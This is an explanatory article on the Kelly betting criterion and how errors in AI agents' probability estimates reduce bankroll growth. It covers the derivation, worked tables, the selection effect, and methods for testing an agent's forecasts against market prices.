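# Kelly betting by AI agents whose probability estimates are wrong

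## The Kelly rule and what it assumes about probabilities

The Kelly criterion is a formula that uses the odds and the probability of winning to calculate what share of a bettor's available money, or bankroll, to stake on a favourable bet. If the probability is right, a bettor who stakes that share every time will in the long run grow richer than one who stakes any other share. John Kelly introduced the formula in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), and gamblers and investors later adopted it. It has recently become relevant to people who run AI agents because some agents now bet on their own forecasts, which are only estimates of the probability the formula needs.

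### Why not simply maximise expected money

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money, each dollar staked earns an average profit of 20 cents. A bettor who wants the largest expected bankroll must therefore stake all of it on every flip. Starting from $25, ten such flips give an expected bankroll of about $155, but the bettor has a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing and a 0.6% chance of ending with $25,600. Thorp (2006) shows in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* that after n all-in bets, each won with probability p, the probability of ruin is 1 − pⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. Minimising the chance of ruin is also a poor goal, because it leads to the smallest bet the house allows and almost no gain.

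A bettor between these extremes stakes a fixed share f of the bankroll each time. At even money, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, the bankroll is the starting sum times (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L, regardless of their order. Each bet therefore adds either ln(1 + f) or ln(1 − f) to the logarithm of the bankroll, and over many bets the average addition approaches its expected value, which is the growth rate.

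Kelly was careful to say that the choice of the logarithm had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. The reason was that it is "the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets", so the law of large numbers applies to it. (The economist Paul Samuelson, a critic of the approach whose letters Ziemba (2016) discusses, objected that people with other attitudes to risk need not want the fastest growth.)

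### The formula

Let p be the probability of winning and b the net odds, meaning the profit on each unit staked if the bet wins. Even money is b = 1. The growth rate for a stake f is

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

With no stake there is no growth. For a favourable bet the growth rate first rises with f, then falls, and it drops without limit as f approaches 1, because a single loss then takes nearly everything. The peak is where the slope is zero:

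pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f).

Multiplying out leaves pb − (1 − p) = bf, and dividing by b gives the Kelly stake:

f* = p − (1 − p)/b.

If f* comes out negative, the bet is unfavourable and the bettor stays out.

For the 60% coin, f* is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20% of the bankroll. A bettor with $25 stakes $5 on the first flip, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss. The growth rate is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201, or about 2.0% per flip. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2017) reports that after 300 flips the median outcome is $10,504, while the mean is about $3.2 million because of a few extremely lucky sequences.

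They also had 61 people play the game for real money, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals. The players knew that the coin favoured heads 60 to 40, had half an hour, and could win at most $250. In simulations, betting a constant fraction between 10% and 20% of the bankroll reached the cap about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the players reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip. The average stake was 15%, but individual players alternated between tiny and huge bets, and two thirds of them bet on tails at some point. Since the players knew the true probability, their losses came from how they bet.

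### Prices, edges and scores

On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The market price q, read as a probability, is what such a contract costs: one selling at 40 cents implies a 40% chance. Ordinary odds convert to the same scale through q = 1/(1 + b), so net odds of 1.5 to 1 also imply 40%. A contract bought at q earns 1 − q if it pays, which makes the net odds (1 − q)/q. Putting that into the formula gives the version that Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, use:

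f* = (p − q)/(1 − q).

A trader who believes an event has a 70% chance and sees a contract on it priced at 60 cents stakes a quarter of the bankroll. If the trader's probability p is below the price q, the trader buys the opposite contract and stakes (q − p)/q of the bankroll.

The edge is the expected profit per unit staked, p/q − 1. In the example just given, the believed edge, which uses the trader's own 70% estimate, is about 17 cents on the dollar. The true edge uses the event's real probability, and is zero if that probability is 60%.

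Traders often use "edge" for the gap p − q. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Beyond Forecasting*, where they built an agent that trades on the prediction market Polymarket, and they track p/q − 1 separately. The two quantities can differ widely. A ten-point gap at a price of 5 cents is an edge of 200%, and the Kelly stake is about 11% of the bankroll. At 85 cents, the same gap is an edge of 12%, but the Kelly stake is 67%, because f* equals the edge divided by the net odds, which are very short for a strong favourite.

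Bookmakers and racetracks keep a share of the money staked, called the takeout or margin. A track that collects $100 and pays back $90 has a takeout of 10%, which a bettor must overcome to make any profit.

Calibration and the log score are two measures of a forecaster's quality. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a probability of 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave 80% to an event that occurred scores ln 0.8 = −0.22, and someone who gave it 50% scores −0.69.

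Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a Kelly bet at market price q multiplies the bankroll of a bettor with probability p by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not. For the coin, these factors are 1.2 and 0.8. The change in the log of the bankroll is therefore the bettor's log score minus the market's. With no fees or takeout, a full-Kelly bettor ends a run of bets richer exactly when its total log score is higher than that of the prices it traded at.

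### More than two outcomes

Kelly found that in a race with several runners where the track takes no cut, a bankroll grows fastest when the bettor spreads all of it over the runners in proportion to their probabilities of winning. If three horses have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, the bettor stakes those shares of the bankroll on them, whatever the posted odds. Part of this money works like cash held back, because bets made in proportion to the market's own probabilities return the same amount whichever horse wins. Only the rest is a real bet, and its size depends on how far the bettor disagrees with the market.

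This no longer works when the track takes a cut, because bets that cancel out now lose money. The bettor has to hold some actual cash back, and Kelly gives a procedure for finding how much. Suppose a track with 10% takeout rates the same three horses as equally likely and returns $2.70 per dollar on any of them. The procedure puts 21.4% of the bankroll on the first horse, 1.4% on the second and nothing on the third. The second bet loses 19 cents on the dollar on average, but it serves as a small insurance policy because it pays if the second horse wins and the first bet is lost.

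### The long run

Kelly compared his rule only with others that divide the money in the same fixed way every time, and said that the wider theorems were still missing. Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) supplied them. It compares a Kelly bettor, who maximises the expected logarithm of the bankroll, with a rival who may use any strategy, including one that reacts to past results. As the target sum becomes very large, the Kelly bettor's expected time to reach it becomes shorter than the rival's. Unless the rival's strategy comes close to Kelly's in the long run, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's fortune to the rival's grows without bound, with probability one.

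These theorems assume independent repetitions of the same game and money that can be divided into arbitrarily small amounts. The result about time also requires a favourable game and a technical condition that common games usually satisfy. Thorp adds that the probabilities may change from bet to bet, as long as the bettor recomputes the stake each time. Breiman showed that when the number of bets and the target are fixed, other strategies give a better chance of reaching the target, though the Kelly stake remains a good approximation.

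Kelly's long-run advantage can also take many bets to appear. Thorp works through the example of a coin that lands heads 53% of the time, a respectable advantage by gambling standards. The Kelly stake is 6% of the bankroll, and the bankroll takes about 385 bets to double. Results vary so much that a bettor who stakes correctly every time still has more than a one-in-four chance of being behind after those 385 bets. The results of a few dozen bets therefore depend mostly on luck, which makes them a poor test of a staking rule.

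Thorp also put the rule into practice. The information theorist Claude Shannon, whose theory Kelly's paper built on, showed it to him at MIT in 1960, shortly after Thorp had worked out how to count cards at blackjack. Thorp used it at the tables, described it in *Beat the Dealer* in 1962, and then applied it in the securities markets, where he placed $80 billion of what he called "bets" over thirty years. Blackjack suited the rule unusually well. A deck has a known composition, so a careful counter can work out the edge from the cards already dealt, whereas nobody can work out the probability of an election result that way.

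### What the rule takes as given

The derivation above uses p both for how often the bet actually wins, in the growth rate, and for the probability the bettor enters, in the stake formula. The result depends on these being equal, but the derivation includes no way to check this.

The Kelly rule also needs p to be a probability, not just a yes-or-no answer. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compared formulas for merging two assessments of one yes/no question, such as two answers from language models. For inputs of 30% and 80%, standard formulas gave results from 55% to 86%. These are all above 50%, so a test that counts right and wrong answers would score them alike. At even money, however, the Kelly stake would be 10% of the bankroll for the lowest result and 72% for the highest.

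The trader must also know the payoffs. If an order is large enough to move the price, or the trader forgets a fee, the actual b differs from the one used to compute the stake. The formula also assumes that a losing bettor loses only the stake. This is not true of short sales or positions bought on credit, for which Thorp gives a more general formula.

The rule also assumes that there are many bets and that the winnings go back into the bankroll. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and forbids him to reinvest what he wins. His winnings don't compound, so he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. Kelly also conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs a fortune against being broke. The simple formula also sizes only one bet at a time. Thorp notes that blackjack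 players generally cut their stakes when they play several hands at once, and a trader with twenty open positions is in much the same situation.

An AI agent on a prediction market can come fairly close to meeting most of these conditions. It can see the prices, it has many contracts to bet on, and it reinvests by default. The exception is the probability, which the agent has to estimate itself.

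### Where AI agents meet the rule

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an American prediction market, from January to March 2026, and had them trade on Polymarket too from February. Every 15 to 45 minutes, the models decided what to buy or sell and how much, with at most 15% of the account in any one market. In Wang and colleagues' agent, by contrast, a forecasting module supplies p, and ordinary code outside the language model computes the Kelly stake, (p − q)/(1 − q), and bets a quarter of it. Betting a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake is called fractional Kelly.

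In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting retail customers' agents trade Kalshi contracts (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). The customer describes a strategy, the agent turns it into fixed rules, and the customer has to approve them before any trade. If those rules include automatic purchases, a customer with no training in bet sizing may be approving a staking rule.

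Developers have also used Kelly's criterion to score agents. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) simulates a season of football betting and, after each matchday, gives the agent a reward equal to the change in the logarithm of its bankroll. An agent that maximises its expected reward under its own probabilities is a full-Kelly bettor, whether or not those probabilities are accurate.

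## Working out what a wrong probability costs

An agent that puts a wrong probability into the Kelly formula stakes too much or too little. Its bankroll then grows at a rate that depends on that stake and the true probability. The cost of the error is the difference between this growth rate and the one the right stake would have given.

### The growth curve

For small edges, a simple approximation shows how growth depends on the stake. Let X be the profit on each unit staked, so that at even money X is either +1 or −1. A stake f multiplies the bankroll by 1 + fX, and the growth rate is the expected value of ln(1 + fX). When x is small, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. Taking expected values gives

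g(f) ≈ mf − s²f²/2,

where m is the edge (the mean of X) and s² is the variance of X. Strictly, the second term should contain the mean of X², which is s² + m², but m² hardly matters when the edge is small.

The first term is the expected profit. The second is the cost of fluctuations: a bankroll that gains 10% and then loses 10% ends 1% down. Doubling the stake doubles the first term and quadruples the second. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at f* = m/s², where the growth rate is g* = m²/(2s²). A bettor who stakes c times the Kelly stake gets

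g(cf*) ≈ cm²/s² − c²m²/(2s²) = (2c − c²)g*.

Betting half the Kelly stake therefore gives 75% of the maximum growth rate, and betting double gives no growth. Above double, the bankroll shrinks. At three times the Kelly stake, it shrinks three times as fast as it would have grown at the Kelly stake.

*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) gives figures for a blackjack player who wins 51% of even-money bets. The growth column matches the formula, and the last column shows the player's chance of doubling the bankroll before losing half of it.

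| Stake, as a multiple of the Kelly stake | Growth, as a share of the maximum | Chance of doubling before halving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 89% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 56% |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 50% |

Ziemba and MacLean note in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* that if spare cash earns interest, the double-Kelly bettor's wealth does grow, but only at the interest rate. The bettor could get the same growth without the risk by leaving the money in a savings account.

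The exact growth curve differs slightly from the parabola. *The Kelly Criterion and Utility Function Optimisation for Stochastic Binary Games* (Miller, 2025) shows that every favourable even-money game has a single break-even stake, below which the bankroll grows and above which it shrinks. For the 60% coin, the break-even stake is 38.9%, just under double the Kelly stake of 20%. At 40%, the bankroll shrinks by about 0.24% a flip.

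The approximation is much worse for long shots and strong favourites. At a price of 5 cents and a true probability of 15%, m/s² gives a stake of 3.9% of the bankroll instead of 10.5%. At a price of 85 cents and a true probability of 95%, it gives 179% instead of 67%. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) describes a case in which a stake computed from such approximations and then forced back into the permitted range produced the lowest possible growth instead of the highest. An agent should compute its stakes with the exact formula, and people can use the parabola to reason about errors.

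### A believed 60% that is wrong

Suppose an agent believes that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and bets 20% of its bankroll on heads each time, at even money. The table shows the exact growth per bet for several true probabilities of heads.

| True probability | Right stake | Growth at the right stake | Growth at the 20% stake | Growth lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.00% | −2.04% | 2.04 |
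| 55% | 10% | 0.50% | −0.01% | 0.51 |
| 60% | 20% | 2.01% | 2.01% | 0.00 |
| 65% | 30% | 4.57% | 4.04% | 0.53 |
| 70% | 40% | 8.23% | 6.07% | 2.16 |

If the true probability is 55%, the agent stakes double the right amount. After 100 bets its typical bankroll is down by about 1%, even though it had an advantage on every bet, whereas the right stake would have produced growth of 65%. If the true probability is 65%, the agent stakes two thirds of the right amount, and after 100 bets its typical bankroll is 57 times the starting sum, compared with 97 times at the right stake.

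Overestimating a probability reduces absolute growth by almost the same amount as underestimating it by an equal margin, here 0.53 points against 0.51. After 100 bets, either error leaves the agent with about 60% of what the right stake would have produced. Warnings about Kelly betting often suggest that overestimating is far more harmful. *Who has the best probabilities* (2025), for example, correctly says that the expected gain "rapidly declines" when a bettor has overestimated the edge and bets too much.

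The approximation explains why. An agent with a believed edge of m′ stakes m′/s², and putting this stake into the growth formula gives a loss of

(m′ − m)²/(2s²).

Because the error is squared, its sign doesn't matter. At even money, s² is close to 1 and an error of ξ in the probability changes the edge by 2ξ, so the loss is about 2ξ². An error of five points therefore reduces growth by about half a percentage point, and an error of ten points reduces it by about two, as in the table.

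For a given belief, an overestimate loses a larger share of the available growth than an equally large underestimate, because the true probability is lower and so the true edge is smaller. Half a point of growth is everything the agent could have earned when the true probability is 55%, but about a ninth of what it could have earned when it is 65%.

Overbetting also carries more risk. In Ziemba's blackjack figures, staking half the Kelly amount gives the same growth rate as staking one and a half times the Kelly amount, but the smaller stake gives an 89% chance of doubling the bankroll before halving it and the larger only 56%. Underbetting can at worst reduce growth to zero, while growth has no lower limit as the stake approaches the whole bankroll. However, an agent whose estimate is too low can still lose money if the estimate leads it to buy the opposite contract. If heads has a true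 probability of 55% and a price of 50 cents, an agent that believes the probability is 45% stakes 10% of its bankroll on tails, and the bankroll shrinks by 1.5% a bet.

### Errors that vary from bet to bet

A real agent will overestimate some probabilities and underestimate others. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) calculates how such errors affect growth on even-money bets whose true probability is close to a half. If the true probability is 0.5 + δ and the bettor's estimate is 0.5 + δ + ξ, a full-Kelly bettor's wealth grows at a rate of about 2(δ² − ξ²). Growth reaches zero when the error is as large as the true advantage, as when the bettor believes the probability is 60% and it is actually 55%.

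They then let the error vary randomly, following a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The bettor stays out whenever its estimate falls below 50%. Its expected growth rate is

2(δ² − σ²)Φ(δ/σ) + 2σδφ(δ/σ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. If σ is half of δ, the bettor keeps 76% of the growth it would have had with perfect knowledge. If the two are equal it keeps 24%, and if σ is twice δ the bankroll shrinks faster than perfect knowledge would have made it grow. With no true advantage at all, the bettor loses σ² per bet, or 0.25% when its typical error is five points. It loses this even at fair prices and with no fees, because it goes on making risky bets that have no expected profit.

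Staying out when its estimate falls below 50% helps the bettor avoid some of the worst mistakes. If it bets on the other side instead, its expected growth is 2(δ² − σ²), which is zero when the typical error σ equals the true advantage δ. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) finds the same threshold for investors who size positions by their own estimates, with full Kelly having no positive expected growth once the noise in the estimates is as large as the signal.

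Aldous and Bruss also looked for an adjustment that would help a bettor who knows the typical size of its errors, but in preliminary work they found it hard to improve on the plain Kelly rule. That makes sense if the bettor doesn't know how large true advantages tend to be, though a bettor who does can gain by staking less.

The loss from a wrong probability grows with the square of the error in many decisions besides betting. Aldous and Bruss argue that a small error in a probability shifts the chosen action by a proportionate amount, and that the payoff curve is nearly flat close to the best action, so a small shift loses very little. An agent whose probabilities are off by two percentage points at even money gives up about 0.08 percentage points of growth per bet. An error of ten points loses 25 times as much, so a few large errors can reduce growth more than many small ones.

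Their model assumes unbiased estimates, so the errors average out across events with the same true probability. Unbiased estimates can still be miscalibrated. Suppose every coin is fair, and an agent gives half of them a 55% chance of heads and the other half 45%. Its estimates are unbiased because they average 50%. But the coins it rates at 55% land heads only half the time, and it bets heads on those coins. This is an instance of the selection effect, the overestimate that arises because a bettor bets only where its own estimate looks favourable. Aldous and Bruss point out that unbiasedness and calibration nearly coincide when errors are small. In betting, though, the errors need to be small compared with the gap between the true probability and the price, which may be only a few percentage points.

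### Who is closer to the truth

So far the price has stayed at 50 cents. At other prices, the agent's profit depends on how its errors compare with the market's. Aldous and Bruss show this with two friends who disagree about an event's probability and bet with each other at the midpoint of their estimates. The further apart their estimates are, the more they bet. If both friends' estimates are unbiased, each friend's average gain is proportional to the other's mean squared error minus their own, so the more accurate friend makes money on average.

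For Kelly bets there is an exact version. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. For a yes/no event with probabilities p and q, this is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) usually differ.

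At fair odds, each outcome multiplies a full-Kelly bettor's bankroll by belief/price, so the growth rate is the average of ln(belief/price), weighted by the true probabilities. Since ln(belief/price) equals ln(truth/price) − ln(truth/belief), the growth rate splits into two divergences, as Grady and colleagues set out:

growth = D(truth‖market) − D(truth‖belief).

The first term is the growth available to someone who knows the true probabilities. The second is the growth lost by betting on wrong ones. For the coin with a true probability of 55% and a belief of 60%, the terms are 0.50% and 0.51%, and their difference is the −0.01% in the table. The bettor makes money in the long run only if its beliefs are closer to the truth than the prices are, by this measure.

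The second term does not depend on the market price. If the true probability is 55% and the agent believes 60%, the error reduces growth by 0.51 percentage points whether the price is 50 cents or 30 cents. At 30 cents, an agent that knew the true probability would earn 13.5% a bet, so the mistaken agent still earns 12.9%. The same error can therefore be harmless in one market and ruinous in another, depending on how wrong the price is.

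Closeness in this sense can differ from closeness in percentage points. Suppose an event's true probability is 95%, the contract costs 90 cents, and the agent believes 99%. The agent is off by four points and the market by five, yet the agent stakes 90% of its bankroll when it should stake 50%, and it loses that stake the one time in twenty that the event doesn't happen. D(truth‖market) is 1.7% and D(truth‖belief) is 4.1%, so the bankroll shrinks by about 2.5% a bet. Near 0% and 100%, errors of a few points can cause large losses, which is why Aldous and Bruss exclude such events from their squared-error rule. An agent that states a probability of 100% stakes everything, and the divergence is infinite if there is any chance that it is wrong.

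Fees raise the standard further. Grady and colleagues estimate the margin in the football odds they used at about 5.3%. If a bookmaker spreads that margin evenly over two outcomes it rates as equally likely, a bet that pays $1 costs 52.65 cents. A bettor who knows that the true chance is 55% grows by 0.11% a bet, instead of 0.50% without the margin. One who believes it is 60% loses 0.40% a bet, because the error still lowers growth by 0.51 points. Being slightly more accurate than the market isn't enough to make money at these odds.

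The formula also assumes that the bettor can take either side. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff* (2026) shows what changes when stakes on an outcome cannot be negative. If the bettor's probability is above the price, the value it sees in the bet equals the divergence between its belief and the market. If its probability is below the price, the value is zero even though the divergence is positive, because an agent that can only buy "yes" contracts cannot profit from one it considers too expensive.

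An agent cannot find out how much growth its error loses by examining its own calculations, because it always expects to grow at a rate of D(belief‖market). An agent that believes 60% expects to grow 2.01% a bet. If the true probability is 55%, the right stake is 10%, but the agent would calculate that staking 10% lowers its growth by 0.51 points, to 1.50%. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) proves the general result for investment portfolios. Under the mistaken beliefs that would justify it, a wrong portfolio appears to beat the truly best one. The apparent advantage is D(belief‖truth), while the actual loss is D(truth‖belief).

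The average difference between the agent's log scores and the market's log scores estimates the gap between their divergences from the true probabilities, though nobody can observe either divergence separately without knowing those probabilities. A reliable estimate takes many bets. In Aldous and Bruss's analysis of forecasting tournaments scored by squared error, a forecaster with a typical error of 15 points beats one with a typical error of 20 points only about 75% of the time over 100 questions. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) notes that people often read Kelly betting as a contest in estimating the true distribution, and shows that over a finite number of races the gambler also faces a trade-off between faster growth and the probability of success.

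### Losses from estimated inputs

The calculations above assume that the true probabilities are known. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) uses real races, where they are unknown. Metel randomly divided 6,000 races run at Tokyo Racecourse from 2002 to 2016 into five groups of 1,200. A regression model estimated each horse's chance of winning from factors such as its age, the weight it carried, the past wins of its jockey and trainer, and the final odds. Metel then applied several staking rules to these estimates, starting each with a bankroll of 500.

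| Staking rule | Average final bankroll | Races bet on | Average bet per race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 1,038 | 493 | 12.60 |
| Half Kelly | 743 | 493 | 5.39 |
| Full Kelly with averaged probabilities | 1,044 | 502 | 12.90 |
| Robust rule, strictest version | 1,244 | 250 | 21.08 |

The rule with averaged probabilities replaced the model's single best estimate with the average of all statistically plausible estimates. This changed the probabilities by only 0.0012 on average, so it made almost no difference. The robust rule selected bets whose expected growth would hold up with 99% probability, given the uncertainty in the regression. It skipped about half the races that full Kelly bet on, staked 15% less in total, and finished with about 20% more money.

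Metel introduces the study by saying that estimated probabilities lead to overbetting, but the results show little sign of it. Half Kelly should keep 75% of the growth if the full stakes are right, and more if they are too large. Here it kept a little over half, measured on the logarithms of the average final bankrolls, though with only five runs, one lucky run could account for much of this. The robust rule seems to have gained from selecting races more strictly rather than from smaller bets, since it bet more per race than full Kelly did. Metel also appears to have fitted the regression to the same races the rules then bet on. If so, the estimates suited those races better than any real forecast would have, and the test understates what estimation errors cost. The simulation also gave the rules the final odds before betting and assumed that their bets did not move those odds.

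Investors choosing a portfolio of shares face a similar problem, because they must estimate average returns (means), how much each return varies (variances), and how returns move together (covariances). *The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances* (Chopra and Ziemba, 2011; first published in 1993) compared errors in these three inputs. The study used monthly returns on ten shares from the Dow Jones index, changed the inputs by random amounts, and measured how much worse the resulting portfolios were for the investor. Ziemba and MacLean summarise the damage from errors in means, variances and covariances as a ratio of about 20 to 2 to 1. For investors who maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, as Kelly bettors do, the ratio was about 100 to 3 to 1. These investors put most of their money into the few assets with the best estimated returns, so a small error in a mean can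 move a large part of the portfolio.

These ratios do not carry over directly to a yes/no contract, where the probability and the price determine both the mean and the variance. The weakness is the same, though, because the edge is a small difference between two larger numbers, and a modest error in the probability becomes a large error in the edge. At even money, estimating a 55% chance as 60% overstates the probability by only one eleventh but doubles both the estimated edge and the stake.

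## Testing an agent's probabilities on the bets it would place

Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so the owner of a betting agent cannot measure the error in any one forecast. But the owner can check for errors across many forecasts. The owner first collects forecasts that the agent sealed before the outcome, along with the market price at the time, then compares the agent's log scores with the market's and draws a calibration curve. The owner then repeats the scoring and the curve on only the bets that the staking rule would select. This last step is essential because an agent can look well calibrated across all its forecasts and still be far too optimistic about the ones it bets on.

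### Collecting forecasts and prices

A forecast is sealed if the agent cannot change it once the outcome is known. Even then, a language model's training data may cover the event, so testers use events that resolve after those data end or disguise the names and dates in older ones.

The market price must come from the same moment as the agent's forecast. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared language models with the prediction market Manifold using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Final market prices would have had an unfair advantage, because traders kept updating them until the events resolved, so the paper used the price on the date when each model's training data ended. Even so, the models' Brier scores were 1.61 to 2.64 times as high as the market's.

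A betting test should use a price at which the agent could have bought, because the midpoint between the buying and selling prices makes every bet look cheaper than it was. The owner should also keep the forecasts that led to no bet, to compare them with the ones that led to a bet.

### Scoring the forecasts against the price

An evaluator can subtract the market's log score from the agent's for each event. The average difference is the growth rate, before fees, of a bankroll bet at full Kelly on the agent's forecasts, so a negative average means those bets would have shrunk the bankroll.

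Other scores can give the opposite answer. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) construct an event with three outcomes whose true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. The market's prices are 80%, 10% and 10%, and the forecaster's probabilities are 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster is closer to the truth than the market by squared error (the Brier score), yet a Kelly bettor using this forecast loses 28% of the bankroll on average. Gu, Kagan and colleagues see this as a failure of the Kelly rule, which treats the forecast as true. The log score also ranks the forecaster below the market, with expected scores of −2.73 and −2.09, because it penalises giving only 4% to the most likely outcome much more heavily than the Brier score does.

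The comparison needs many events. At even money, a bettor with a correct Kelly stake of f* grows at about f*²/2 per bet, while the result of a single bet varies by about f* in either direction. It therefore takes about 16/f*² bets for the average growth to reach twice its standard error. An agent that correctly estimates a 55% probability when the market price implies 50% has a Kelly stake of 10%, so its owner needs about 1,600 independent bets to confirm the advantage. Ten contracts on the same election provide much less evidence than ten independent bets.

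The score must also use the same numbers as the staking rule. Testers often pull extreme forecasts towards the middle before scoring, because a single forecast of 0% for something that happens gives a score of minus infinity. If the staking code then uses the original forecasts, the test has removed the errors that would lose the most money.

Market prices can be wrong too. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that sports contracts were well calibrated midway through their lives but not in the last ten minutes before settlement. Parlays, which pay only if several events all happen, carried an extra markup even when the separate events were priced accurately. An owner should score such contracts separately, because beating a poor price in one kind of market is no evidence of an advantage in the others.

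### Drawing the calibration curve

A calibration curve groups forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the share of events that happened in each bin against the average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. An ECE of 0.12 means that forecasts and frequencies differ by 12 percentage points on average.

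In small samples, forecast probabilities and observed frequencies differ by chance. With 300 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.06. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) gives an example from 178 settled Polymarket contracts. In the worst of ten bins, contracts with an average price of 25 cents paid out 12% of the time. That bin held 33 contracts, so the gap was 1.7 standard errors, which is not unusual for the worst of ten bins. Across the six bins at or below 55 cents, the prices implied 60 payouts and 50 occurred. This fits the well-known tendency of bettors to overpay for long shots, but the sample is too small to establish that they did so here.

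### Why the selected bets look better than they are

Suppose every market price is exactly right, and the agent's forecasts differ from the prices by random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five percentage points. The agent buys whichever side it considers underpriced, but only if its forecast differs from the price by more than three points. It then bets on 55% of the markets, and the average gap on those bets is about six points. At a price of 50 cents, the agent believes it has an edge of about 12%, but its true edge is zero because the gaps are all forecasting errors, and the three-point rule selects the largest ones.

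Demanding a larger gap makes this selection effect worse, as the following figures for full-Kelly bets at 50 cents show.

| Smallest gap the agent bets on | Share of markets it bets on | Average believed gap | True gap | Growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 100% | 4.0 points | 0 | −0.5% |
| 3 points | 55% | 6.1 points | 0 | −0.9% |
| 8 points | 11% | 10.1 points | 0 | −2.2% |

A stricter threshold reduces the total loss by reducing the number of bets, but the three-point threshold prevents only about 5% of that loss because the bets it rules out are small.

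If prices are sometimes wrong, part of the gap is real. Let the true probability differ from the price with a standard deviation of τ, and let the agent's errors have a standard deviation of σ. If both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero and are independent, then

average true gap = believed gap × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If market prices are typically off by three percentage points and the agent's estimates by five, only 26% of the gap the agent sees between its estimate and the price is real. A six-point gap is then a real edge of about 1.6 points, which fees could easily exceed.

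*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. An analyst who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. The shortfall shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. It is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, a figure that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected from 0.22.

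A betting agent usually makes many separate decisions to bet or pass, while Smith and Winkler's analyst chooses one option from a list. Gelman (2026) discusses the case of many separate decisions in *The optimizer's curse* and notes that the decisions themselves may be sound. The mistake is to add up the estimated values of the chosen options without correcting for overestimation. A Kelly bettor makes that mistake with every stake, because the stake depends on the size of the believed edge. The overestimate grows if a better-informed counterparty chooses which bets to offer.

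Three figures from the bets the rule selected show whether the effect is present in an agent's record: the agent's average probability for the side it bought, the average price of that side, and the share of bets that won. In the example with the three-point threshold, these are 56%, 50% and 50%. If the share of wins is close to the average price, the agent's disagreements with the market contained no information.

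### A calibrated agent that loses money

An agent can have a perfect calibration curve and still lose on every kind of bet it makes. Suppose it gives every event a probability of 60%. Half of the events have a true probability of 70% and the other half 50%, and the market prices them all correctly. Overall, 60% of the events happen, so the agent is perfectly calibrated.

On the 50% events, the agent considers "yes" underpriced and stakes 20% of its bankroll on it. On the 70% events, it buys "no" and stakes 14%. The bankroll shrinks by 2.0% a bet on the first group and by 2.2% on the second. After 100 bets, the typical bankroll is down by 88%.

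The agent's average log score is −0.673, which is worse than the market's −0.652. The selected bets also show the problem, because the agent gives the sides it buys an average chance of 50%, but they win only 40% of the time.

A betting agent needs to be calibrated given the market price. Among events that it considers 60% likely and the market prices at 50%, about 60% should happen, and likewise for every other combination of forecast and price. An agent that meets this condition makes money on average, before fees, whenever it bets on a disagreement with the market.

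*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) gives a real example from Italian football. Its model's probabilities for home wins had a calibration slope of 0.995, very close to the ideal of 1. The market's slope was 1.103, which means its probabilities were slightly too cautious. The market still forecast better, because its probabilities varied more between likely and unlikely wins. The paper argues that a calibrated but less informative forecast remains usable for any decision that depends on the probability. That may be true of decisions that don't involve a market price, but a bettor who trades on such a forecast is like the agent that gives 60% every time.

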